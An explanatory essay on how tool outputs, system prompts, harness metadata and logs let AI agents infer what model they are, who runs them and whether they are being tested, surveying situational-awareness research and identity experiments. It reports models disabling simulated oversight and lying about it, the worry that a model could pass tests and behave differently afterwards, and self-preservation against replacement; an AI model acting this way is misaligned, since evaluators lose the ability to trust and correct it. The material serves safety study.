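# How tool outputs, logs and files reveal to an AI system what it is and who runs it

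## What would it mean for a system not to know what it is?

AI developers increasingly deploy language models as agents, which work through a task in steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading what the tools return. Much of this text, such as error messages, file paths, log entries and search results, comes from software or from people who never had the agent in mind. Some of it contains evidence about the agent itself, for instance that it is an AI, which model it is, or which company runs it. Researchers usually call a model's grasp of such facts "situational awareness". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models are starting to show it reliably, both in outside evaluators' experiments and in developers' own tests before release. Research into what causes it and whether it can be prevented is at an early stage.

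Here, "leakage" means information about a system flowing into it, though security engineers mostly use the word for secrets that flow out. A model "knows" that it is under test if it can use that fact in producing its output. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly defines situational awareness by a system's observable output, and neither definition assumes anything about consciousness or experience.

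### An agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why one test in a software project fails. The model reads other text before this request. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles the context, which is all the text the model can read at a given moment. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before anything the user writes. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user's message is the bottom layer of a much larger prompt. The harness places details above that message, such as the current working directory and the shell, the program that accepts typed commands.

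The model answers with a tool call, structured text that requests a run of the test. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness executes the command, often inside a sandbox (a closed computing environment with no route to other systems), and adds the result to the context. This result, called a tool output, is in this case an error message with the path of the file where the fault arose and the version number of some installed software. The model requests the file, reads it, proposes a change and requests the test again. When the test passes, the model writes its reply to the programmer and the loop stops. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) similarly describes a harness as a loop that takes the user's input and uses the model to generate tool calls or responses. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how a single turn can include hundreds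 of tool calls and how the prompt lengthens as the conversation grows.

By the end, most of the context may be text that neither the programmer nor the operator chose. The path in the error message is an environment artifact, a trace in the agent's surroundings that nobody put there to inform it. If the path includes a folder named after a company or a well-known test for AI models, it is also a clue, because it makes one hypothesis about the agent's identity more likely than another.

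### Four facts about identity

An AI system's identity consists of four separate facts: that it is an AI, which model it is, who developed and operates it, and whether it is currently being trained, tested or used. People tend to conflate these facts, but the research literature has good reasons to distinguish them. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long study of whether models might fake good behaviour during training, lists several things a model could learn about its own situation, including what sort of model it is, which laboratory is training it, what reward signal is used and when the training is taking place. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming, has separate entries for a model's knowledge that it is an AI and its knowledge that somebody may be evaluating it.

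A system can know one of these facts without knowing the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt tells the model to respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A German answer is evidence only that the model knows the first fact. The survey also reports that when researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, to describe its current situation, it answered that it was "part of a research study testing AI self-awareness", which the prompt had not stated. That is the fourth fact, and a model could infer it without knowing who was running the study.

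These facts are not fully independent. A system that knows the name of its model also knows that it is an AI model, and very often knows the developer too, since the names of well-known models are public. The link between developer and operator is weaker. A hospital may run a model that a software company trained, and the hospital's name may appear throughout the files while the company's appears nowhere.

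### Knowing a fact and knowing it about oneself

Each of the four becomes self-knowledge only when the system applies it to itself. "A model called X runs on a computer in Mexico" is a third-person fact that anyone could learn from a news story. No amount of detail about X or Mexico obviously implies "I am X," which philosophers call self-locating knowledge.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, build their definition of situational awareness around it. A model M is situationally aware, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

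1. M knows in technical detail how people develop models like M, from training through testing to deployment.
2. M can recognise which of those stages it is currently in.
3. M's knowledge under the first two conditions is self-locating.

Their analogy is Brad Pitt waking up one morning with extreme amnesia. He reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt, so he knows some facts about Brad Pitt but not that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise have accurate information about how developers test models like it and which answers earn high marks, but make no use of it. The third condition adds the step from "these models would get high scores by outputting y" to outputting y.

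The second condition is a little unclear, because "the stage it is currently in" already sounds like a fact about oneself, yet the paper allows a model to meet this condition without meeting the third. In a footnote, Berglund and colleagues require the model to recognise the stage only where that is possible, since training and testing may look identical to it. Keeping a model ignorant of the fourth fact therefore sometimes takes no extra effort, as long as the test looks like the thing it imitates.

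### Why anyone would want ignorance

Safety testing is the most obvious reason to care whether a model knows what it is. Developers test models' behaviour before release, and a model that knows it is being tested, and how such tests work, could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Berglund and colleagues call the result a silent failure, in which the model scores well and nobody learns that the test measured the wrong thing. Researchers have already elicited simple deceptive outputs from models in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* describes models that, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done when confronted. These experiments are evidence of deception under pressure, but they do not establish that self-knowledge caused it.

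Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent may come to pursue it whatever its designers intended. They add that an AI that knows a newer version will replace it might have reason to act against people soon, even if it isn't certain to succeed. This reasoning seems to require a system that represents itself as something that can be switched off, so it would not apply to a system without that representation.

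The same thought applies to oracles, meaning AI systems that answer questions and take no other action. In January 2023, the researchers Rubi and Johannes gave the example of a highly trusted oracle that someone asks about the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted either way. Since both predictions would be accurate, an oracle that takes account of its own influence could choose between them to steer the market. An oracle that does not realise its answers can affect anything could not do this.

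### The self-unaware oracle

Steven Byrnes had tried to turn that intuition into a design in a July 2019 post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, which he labelled preliminary brainstorming. He proposed a system that takes in data about the world, perhaps the whole internet, and learns to predict hidden parts of the data from the visible parts. In doing so, it builds a world model, an internal representation of what exists and how things behave. Unusually, this world model should contain no specially marked entry for the system itself, any part of it, or anything it causes.

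Byrnes imagined a system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. Its world model may include the fact, learned from news stories, that a new AI project is using that supercomputer. The system will not conclude that the project is "me", because nothing in its world model corresponds to that word. It is permanently in the position of the amnesiac actor because of how it is built. Byrnes wrote that "you can't derive a first-person perspective from any amount of third-person information" and compared the point to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is".

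People would use such a system by asking for conditional predictions. To cure cancer, they would ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years. If a scientist in that scenario combines therapies X and Y, people would then do the same. Byrnes held that a system could not manipulate, deceive or try to preserve itself if it did not know it was a calculation happening in the physical world. He thought the scheme could fail by omission, because a scenario might describe the cure but leave out, as an irrelevant detail, that it starts a plague. This did not particularly worry him, since people could check that the scenario was not wildly improbable and ask follow-up questions about side effects. He thought the answers might be imperfect but would not be manipulative.

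In the most pointed reply in the comments, a commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe. But the commenter objected that nobody knows how to build one, or could tell in advance whether a given system would turn out self-unaware. A system often predicts the world better if it represents itself as one of the things affecting it, so training for good prediction may produce a self-model that no designer intended. Berglund and colleagues later thought it plausible that a large enough language model would similarly come to represent which model it is and who created it, because that would make its picture of the world more accurate.

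Byrnes conceded problems with two of his own examples. He had written that any system which takes an input, computes deterministically and returns an output is self-unaware. A commenter pointed out that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which Byrnes counted as self-aware, can also be a deterministic program, and Byrnes marked the passage as wrong. He had also described an idealised computer that searches for the most economical model of all the data on the internet, and had denied that such a model would contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer". In his correction, he conceded that the search selects a predictive algorithm, and that whether this algorithm is self-unaware is "not so obvious". The second concession is more damaging because it applies to any algorithm found by training rather than written by an engineer, including every modern language model.

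Other commenters doubted that ignorance would make a system safe. One observed that evolution is unaware of its own existence yet produces things that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes replied that the danger depends on how self-preserving behavior arises. A system may do something self-preserving by chance; it may repeat what happened to work, as bacteria do over generations; or it may plan ahead from the start, as people do. He thought only the last was seriously dangerous, and that it required a system to know that its own operations affect the world. That is a fair answer for a single predictor that its builders train once and then leave alone. It is weaker if developers retain projects whose oracles happen to give answers that help those projects survive, a possibility raised in the same discussion, because such selection does not require any system to have a self-model.

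According to a further comment, the danger comes from agency, meaning that a system chooses outputs by their predicted consequences. Adding the sentence "I am running on this specific computer" to a system's memory, or deleting it, would not change whether the system is an agent. Byrnes thought this might well be right, but still hoped that engineers might be able to label some variables as information about the world and others as information about the system, then formally prove that the two never mix.

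Sixteen days after the first post he replaced it with another, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, in which he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". He now thought that cutting a system off from information about its own workings might also make it worse at modelling the world, since it seems useful to know how one came to believe something. He preferred to ask the system questions about an imagined world without advanced AI. In a note later added at the top, he says he is no longer excited about this direction either. Bengio and colleagues proposed something similar in 2025. Their non-agentic "Scientist AI" can make its predictions for a simulated world where it does not exist or has no effect. Neither approach requires the system to be ignorant of what it is, because it can know this and still answer questions about an imagined world, as a person can say who would win a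 fight between two fictional characters.

### Two routes to ignorance

One commenter under the 2019 post suggested keeping the oracle ignorant by removing from its data whatever its own outputs had influenced, but doubted that anyone could do this well. Byrnes agreed that it was very hard and said he meant something different. A system needs to know about both its own operations and their consequences to learn how its choices affect the world. He wanted to block the first kind of knowledge inside the machine, without restricting what the data contained. He saw this as a problem of hardware and software design, closer to computer security than to cleaning data.

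An engineer can try to keep a system from knowing what it is in two ways. The first is to design a world model that has no place for a self. The second is to use an ordinary design, which will form a self-model if the evidence supports one, and remove that evidence from its inputs. With the first approach, a clue such as "this project runs in Mexico" is harmless because the system has no self-model to connect it to. This approach could still fail through a side channel, such as a timing fault that leaks information about the physical machine into the world model. With the second approach, every clue matters because it could help the system form a self-model.

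Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes "STEM AI", a system that would learn only about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, inside a sandbox. Its developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was not thinking about anything outside the sandbox. Hubinger mainly wanted to keep the system from modelling human beings, since a system with no detailed model of people is badly equipped to trick them. As a by-product, the system might also not know who made it.

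Hubinger had doubts about his own proposal. A model that considers only what is in the sandbox could still create other models that consider what lies beyond it. Confinement to technical problems might severely limit the system's uses, although he thought that protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous economic gains. A system whose safety depends on never thinking about people cannot help align AI with people, so it might speed up dangerous technology but not alignment research.

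Rubi and Johannes returned to this choice in 2023 and judged an oracle unaware of its own existence preferable to one that answers about an imaginary world, but much harder to build. Developers would have to either find and remove a trained model's self-conception, which requires strong interpretability tools, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model could never work out that it exists. Even the information that "machines can make predictions" might be enough for it to do so, they suggest. Today's chat assistants are even further from being unaware of themselves because, as Berglund and colleagues note, the later stages of training reward a model for accurate statements about itself.

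All of this concerns systems that answer questions. In a footnote to the 2019 post, Byrnes wrote that a self-unaware agent, unlike an oracle, would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model, with results that would be hard to predict, unless there was a trick he had not thought of. The coding example suggests why. The test passes on the second run because of the change the model proposed, and a system that predicts its surroundings well would probably represent where such changes come from. His follow-up post sets even stricter rules, under which the oracle may not request more data, ask a follow-up question or run a simulation. An agent with tools routinely does all three. Unless somebody finds the missing trick, its operator can only try to clean the inputs, which means working out how much the text returned by each tool reveals and whether anyone can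 remove the revealing parts before the model reads them.

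## How does a clue become knowledge about oneself?

A system can learn about itself from a clue only if it can interpret the clue. Suppose a coding agent reads a file path that contains the name of a well-known test for coding models. The agent needs to know from training that the test exists and that developers run models on it. It also has to infer that the path is evidence of a test, because the path is much more likely to appear during a test than during ordinary work. Finally, it has to apply this to itself, going from "someone is testing a model here" to "I am the model under test".

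Many clues take more interpretation than a name does. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the features that mark a conversation as a test include evaluation terms, a tool for submitting answers, and an unusually formal tone. A person who had never heard of AI testing could read all of these without realizing that the conversation was a test.

An operator who wants to keep an agent from learning what it is or who runs it needs to block only one of the three steps, but has to block it every time. Removing clues from the inputs blocks the inference, while filtering the training data would block the background knowledge.

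### Acting on facts from training

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a fact that appeared only in its training documents. They invented seven chatbots and wrote descriptions of them, such as that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. They then fine-tuned existing language models on these descriptions, without any example of Pangolin answering a question. The test prompt contained the name Pangolin and a question in English. It didn't mention German, and the model could not write out any reasoning first, so a German reply had to draw on the description from training.

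Fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 model on one repeated sentence about each chatbot raised its score across the seven tasks from 2% to at most 6%, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. When they rephrased each description in 300 ways, the score rose to 17%. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, but larger models were better at acting on them, so a model can have the background knowledge and still fail to use it.

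A harder version left out the chatbot's name and mentioned only its maker, the fictitious company Latent AI. The model had to combine one document linking Latent to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best model scored 9%. The two scores come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a clue containing the right name reveals more than one that only points towards it. Berglund and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests. If a prompt named a test's source paper, a model could easily retrieve what it had learned about that paper.

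Training data also contains false and outdated statements about AI systems, so a model has to learn which sources are reliable. In another experiment, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. When one outlet was right about 75% of the chatbots whose behaviour the model had seen, the model gave that outlet's description for 92% of the others. The model only had to recall the right description, not act on it.

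The last experiment added a reward. A model received up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 more for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 training updates, a model that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. A control model that had never seen the Pangolin documents did not learn to write in German and received about a tenth as much reward. The researchers call all of these toy settings. The models were GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, now several generations old. Today's agents can usually reason in writing before they act, which should make it easier to combine facts from separate documents.

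A year later, Laine and colleagues tried to measure self-knowledge directly with the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has over 13,000 questions in seven categories (*Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, 2025). The tasks for models include reporting facts about themselves, recognising text they generated, identifying the setting in which they are running, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge (*The Self-Execution Benchmark*, 2025). *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that even Claude 3 Opus, among the best models at the time, reached only about two-thirds of the maximum score on questions about details such as its name, size and training.

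A good score on such a test could mean that a model worked out its situation or that it memorised the right answer. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined six studies of situational awareness and concluded that those with positive results had not distinguished between these explanations. They also noted that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on a general knowledge test, so SAD may partly measure general ability. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. More generous scoring would have reversed the rating, which covers only models released up to mid-2025.

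That verdict is hard to reconcile with the more confident one in the *International AI Safety Report*. Part of the disagreement is about whether memorised self-knowledge should count. It is still a problem for an operator who wants to keep a model ignorant, because the model can act on a memorised fact just as it can on one it worked out.

### How much is a clue worth?

Clues that reveal little individually can reveal a lot together. Suppose that eight developers each offer eight versions of a model, and that any of sixteen operators might be running it. These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example. They give 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 candidates. If all are equally likely, the system needs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information to identify its own case, where one bit halves the number of candidates. It then reads four pieces of text in the course of its work:

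| Invented clue | What it establishes | Candidates left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of an error message | The developer | 128 | 3 |
| A date | One of two versions | 32 | 2 |
| A time zone | One of four operators | 8 | 2 |
| A user name | The operator | 2 | 2 |

The system now has nine of the ten bits, although none of the text was about AI. The order of the clues affects how much each one adds. If the user name had come before the time zone, it would have supplied all four bits about the operator, and the time zone would have added nothing. Deleting the time zone but leaving the user name therefore withholds no information from the system. Background knowledge also changes how many bits the system needs. A model that learned its own name and version in training only has to distinguish between the sixteen operators, which takes four bits.

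Most real clues make some candidates less likely without ruling them out. The usual measure of such evidence is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the clue if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio for each independent clue. Starting from even odds that a certain company runs the system, three clues with a ratio of 3 give

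1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1,

or a probability of 27/28, about 96%. The starting odds matter a great deal. For a single candidate among 1,024, the same three clues raise the probability to only 27/1,050, or about 2.6%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the clues are independent. Suppose a company's name appears in a file path, a log line and an error message because software copied all three from one setting. The agent then has only one clue, and the correct odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Counting all three would make it far too confident.

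Planted clues lower the ratio. Suppose a certain folder name appears in 90% of the systems a company runs and in 30% of the systems it does not, which gives a ratio of 3. If somebody plants the folder in half of the systems the company does not run, it will appear in 65% of them, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. If the folder is equally common everywhere, the ratio is 1 and the clue carries no information. But an agent that does not know about the planting will still use a ratio of 3, and may become confident of something false.

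These sums show what an ideal reasoner could extract from the text. Language models may extract less, or reach the wrong answer.

### Models that get their own name wrong

The simplest planted clue is a false statement in the system prompt, but a question can also plant one. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through their APIs, without the system prompt that normally names the model. Asked which version of Claude they were, both models answered Claude 2.0. The question was leading, but a model with a firm grasp of its name would have corrected it.

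The researchers then added one line that gave the model either its true name or a competitor's, and asked it to pair words such as "me" and "they" with two model names. When the line was true, GPT-4o paired its own name with the first-person words, and the other name with the rest, in over 98% of cases. It did so in about 6% of cases when the line called it Gemini, and in 0.1% when the line called it Claude. Gemini followed the false line less completely when the line called it GPT. Still, one sentence was usually enough to determine which name a model treated as its own when it had little other information.

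Without a system prompt, a model must rely on its training to identify itself. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an informal survey of 102 models, found that 36 claimed to be a different model on at least one prompt. DeepSeek V3 claimed to be ChatGPT. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Still, most models usually get their name right when asked directly. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a larger survey of 190 models, found that about 60% gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

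Models identify themselves less reliably when the question is indirect. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) put identity questions to 16 models inside stories, puzzles and pictures. One prompt describes a museum exhibit about the model fifty years from now and asks how a sentence beginning "This creation was developed by" would end. If a model evaded the question, another model followed up with increasingly direct ones. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%, the highest being for MiniMax-M2.5. It fell sharply between successive versions, from 61% to 11% for Kimi and from 74% to 14% for Qwen, Alibaba's model. Developers may have trained the newer versions to state their identity more firmly, though Krishna and Jain did not establish this. The exact percentages warrant some caution because some of the prompts invite fiction and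 an AI judged all the conversations without human annotators.

Most of the false claims named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the most likely explanation is training on other models' text. The web contains many conversations in which an AI introduces itself as ChatGPT, so a model may learn that this is what AI assistants are called. Some developers also deliberately train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If true, that could help explain why Kimi called itself Claude, but not why Claude called itself DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Perhaps the language of the question acted as a misleading clue.

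These models start with the wrong prior odds. A model that believes it is ChatGPT still knows that it is an AI, so it is not ignorant in the way that the designers of a self-unaware system wanted.

### Overlooked evidence and false assurances

An agent can also have the right background knowledge and a strong clue yet still draw the wrong conclusion about itself. When a long conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, many harnesses replace the text with a summary, a step called compaction. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, tested one such harness by setting the limit to zero, so that a single message triggered compaction. The logs showed that compaction had occurred, but when Waites asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, the agent accurately explained what compaction is and denied that it had happened.

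Waites then asked the agent whether its context contained a summary. The agent said yes and described the contents correctly. When Waites asked how the summary had got there, the agent answered that the system had supplied it as "a briefing or recap" at the start of the conversation, and it kept to this answer when pressed.

According to Waites, the agent made this mistake because compaction happens between turns and erases the evidence of any change. To recognise the summary as a product of compaction, the agent would have needed to remember the time before it. The mistake is also understandable because a briefing and a compacted conversation can look much the same, so the text may have given the agent little evidence for one over the other. When Waites added a line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the same model immediately answered that there had been one. This is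 a single anecdote, and Waites did not try a false count, which the agent might also have believed.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how agents weigh an unsupported claim about their surroundings against apparent proof. Their agent was selling an invention and had to answer a buyer's questions. The setting was an "NDAI zone", in which two agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program from the outside world. If they reach no deal, the program deletes everything they said. A seller who believes in this protection can safely reveal the whole invention.

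The researchers varied the evidence for the protection. In some runs the agent had only a statement in the prompt that the protection existed. In others it also had the result of an attestation, a check in which the hardware certifies that the right program is running. A judge model scored how much the seller revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The researchers tested ten models on ten inventions under four conditions, repeating each combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs.

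| Evidence in the seller's context | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| Statement that there is no secure environment | 0.303 |
| Claim of a secure environment | 0.445 |
| Claim, with a passing attestation | 0.468 |
| Claim, with a failing attestation | 0.091 |

The claim alone raised disclosure by almost half. A passing attestation added very little on average, but seven models revealed more, three revealed less, and the changes were sometimes large. Disclosure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. A failing attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models. The average fell well below its level in runs where models were told there was no protection, perhaps because a claim that fails its check suggests that somebody is lying.

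Disclosure is an imperfect measure of belief, since a seller might trust the environment and still bargain cautiously. The attestations were simulated and no agent was inside secure hardware, so every agent that trusted the claim was wrong. The results suggest that an operator can often mislead an agent about its situation with a plain false statement, provided nothing else in the context contradicts it.

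### Self-knowledge without a clue

All of the evidence so far reaches a model through its training or its context. Introspection might be another source, one that cleaning the inputs could not remove. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that nobody could derive from the training data alone.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would give an even or an odd number. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o did, with an accuracy advantage of 17%. If Llama's self-knowledge came only from the training examples, GPT-4o should have done at least as well. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself also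 changed, without any new examples of self-prediction.

The ability was narrow, as training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behavior from 32.6% to only 49.4%, and models struggled with longer outputs such as stories. The training also didn't help with broader tests of self-awareness. Binder and colleagues doubt that a model learns its name this way, since "I am GPT-4o" probably appears in its fine-tuning data or its prompt. But they think a model might infer how people are testing or using it from the scope of its own knowledge. For instance, the most recent events a model can recall indicate roughly when its training data ends. That could narrow down the version as effectively as the date in the invented example, even if the context contains no date.

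Later work has been less encouraging about introspection. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares the self-descriptions of twelve models from six laboratories with predictions based on how other models behave, which it argues is a stronger control than Binder's fine-tuned imitator. It found that models' self-descriptions are generic and do not become more accurate as models become more capable. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Lindsey at Anthropic, which reported that models can detect some of their own activations (the numbers passing through the network) and that more capable models do this better. The two findings are compatible, because noticing an internal state is a different task from predicting one's behaviour across many situations.

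A model's behaviour contains plenty of evidence about which model it is. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that identifies models from one-word answers. With 31 questions asked four times each, it picked the right model out of 94 in 91% to 94% of trials, even when a system prompt gave the model a made-up persona. An agent's ordinary output may be less distinctive than answers to chosen questions, but the harness returns that output to the agent's context at every turn. Models currently seem unable to make much use of this evidence. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), they were close to chance at naming the model that had written a text, even with a list of candidates. If models become better at this, an agent might identify itself from its own output even after an operator has removed every clue from the tool outputs.

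## What do system prompts, tool descriptions and memory files tell a system?

A model is most likely to find a plain statement of what it is in the text that people write or harnesses generate for it to read. Before an agent calls its first tool, its context usually contains a system prompt, a description of each tool, some details about the computer, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The operator controls much of this text, so it should be easier to remove clues from it than from other text the model sees.

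### Prompts that state the facts outright

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat apps in August 2024, according to Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*. The version dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers all four facts about identity:

| Fact | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| It is an AI | A list of Anthropic's publicly available models that includes Claude Opus 5 |
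| Which model it is | A statement that Claude Opus 5 is the version currently selected |
| Who develops and operates it | References to Anthropic in both roles |
| Whether it is in training, testing or use | A description of the chat interface and of other products the user can try |

The prompt also has a blank that the software fills with the current date and time, and the prompt gives May 2026 as the last month the model reliably knows about. Some other details would be hard for the model to learn any other way. Users can switch models mid-conversation, so an earlier reply that gives a different model's name may be correct. Anthropic's safeguards may also have redirected a question from another model, Claude Fable 5, to Opus 5.

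The evidence for the fourth fact is the weakest, because a tester can copy a real product's prompt word for word.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) names the model, its family and its maker, and adds that Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 "share the same underlying model". A model in this position probably could not tell from its own abilities which of the two it is. xAI publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok. An unofficial copy in leaked-system-prompts' *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) names the model and its maker in the first sentence.

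Published prompts are an incomplete record of the text models receive. In *System prompts*, Anthropic explains that it publishes one version of each current prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use unpublished versions. Claude receives none of this text when another company uses it through the API, the interface for programs.

Willison (2026) found in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a conversation that did not appear in its published prompt. According to the model's output, the software adds further blocks for tools, memory and other features. Willison also pointed out a gap in xAI's published prompt history, which lacked a line quoted in a retrospective on Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025.

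### Inference without a name

Deleting the name would not make these prompts anonymous. The Grok 3 prompt lists tools for analysing profiles and posts on the social network X, which point to xAI almost as clearly as the name does.

In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically* (May 2026), Phelps asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 what they could infer about the world after their training, using only the conversation in front of them. For each inference, the models had to cite their evidence, rate their confidence, and mark whether it depended on reasoning about their own position as an observer. Phelps ran all three in their web interfaces, and ran Opus 4.7 again in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In all four runs, the model reported that its prompt named it, but most of the inferences used other text.

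GPT-5.5 listed forty. It inferred from a disabled memory tool that the product has a memory feature. Rules for product carousels and clickable items suggested that the interface displays more than plain text. Several clauses about advertising showed how the product makes money, including which subscription plans carry ads.

Phelps had no direct proof that the models were quoting their prompts rather than making them up. Some of their inferences can be checked against other evidence, while others are guesses about people's motives:

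| Inference | Evidence the model cited | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some ChatGPT users see ads (GPT-5.5) | A rule limiting ads to the Free and Go plans | Checkable with a free account |
| The eating-disorder charity NEDA has closed its helpline (Opus 4.7, web) | An instruction to recommend a different helpline | Anthropic's published Opus 5 prompt contains the same instruction |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 came out around 1 October 2025 (Opus 4.7, web) | The date in the model's identifier | Probably two weeks too early, since its first published prompt is dated 15 October |
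| Linux has reached version 7 (Opus 4.7, Claude Code) | The version number of the user's system | Checkable on the Linux project's website |
| Public pressure led Anthropic to take a position on ads (Opus 4.7, web) | An instruction to refer to a company post | Speculation |
| Earlier users disliked therapy-style language (GPT-5.5) | A ban on phrases such as "let's take a breath" | Speculation |

People make the same kind of guess. When Willison saw a long new section on song lyrics in Fable 5.1's prompt, he suspected a link to two music publishers' lawsuit, which had been in the news days earlier. A model whose training ended before the lawsuit could probably infer only that Anthropic was worried about copyright.

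Even direct statements in a prompt can be wrong. The prompts for GPT-5.5 and for Opus 4.7 on the web put Phelps in London, while Gemini's prompt put him in Loughborough, about a hundred miles away. Unless he travelled between the tests, at least one automatic location lookup was wrong.

The models differed on what counted as reasoning about themselves. Opus 4.7 marked its own name as an inference that depended on its position as an observer, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini marked theirs as ordinary inferences. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 also claimed that it could not have learned its name in training, because its training data could not contain the name of an unreleased model. This claim is too strong, since a developer can include the name in the final stages of training. On the web, Opus 4.7 expressed more doubt about the setting than the name, and sought confirmation that the date was real and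 that it was not in a test. GPT-5.5 expressed similar doubt about whether it was deployed under the name in its prompt.

### What the harness adds

Opus 4.7's two sets of inferences barely overlapped. In Claude Code, the model used the file system and tool list, and worked out Phelps's name partly from his home directory. Harnesses add much of this information automatically.

agent_core's *environment.rs*, part of a small open-source harness, shows how this works. The program finds the current folder, the operating system, its version and the date, then writes them into the system prompt. A comment in the code gives the purpose as "giving the model awareness of its environment". The code of another toolkit, Cersei, has fields for the user's name, the current branch and the recent commits in git, the program that records changes to a software project. It can also add a line introducing the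 model as "an agent built on the Cersei SDK".

Workplace products may give the agent much more information about the user. elvex provides the user's full name, e-mail address, job title, department, approximate location and company name, according to its *Conversation metadata reference*. These details help the agent personalise its answers, but they also identify the operator before the user types anything.

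Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts* explains that Claude Code sends "system reminders" during the conversation, besides the system prompt. These include the project's instructions, the available skills, and an attribution line for the model to add to its commits. Most of them still arrive when an operator replaces the whole system prompt. The instructions are in a file called CLAUDE.md, so the file's name is a clue to what the system is wherever the harness mentions it.

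The default prompt also contains the path of the folder for the model's notes, usually under `~/.claude/projects/`. One setting moves this path to the first user message, where the model can still read it. Operators may not notice the reminders, because they do not appear in the stream of messages that the operator's program receives. To see them, operators have to log the raw requests to the model.

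Even an operator who reads every word can miss a clue. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, found that version 2.1.196 of Claude Code could hide information in the sentence that gives today's date, but only if the user had connected the program to a server other than Anthropic's. The apostrophe in "Today's" took one of four nearly identical forms, depending on whether the server's address matched a list of known domains, contained the name of a Chinese AI company or cloud service, did both, or did neither. Slashes instead of hyphens in the date meant that the computer was set to a Chinese time zone. The eight possible combinations could carry up to three bits of information about the operator.

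An Anthropic engineer described the marker as an experiment to detect unauthorised reselling and protect against distillation, according to Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*. The engineer expected a release on 1 July to remove it. Thereallo thought the marker was meant for Anthropic's servers, not the model. But the model received the marker too, and a model trained on the published explanation might be able to decode it.

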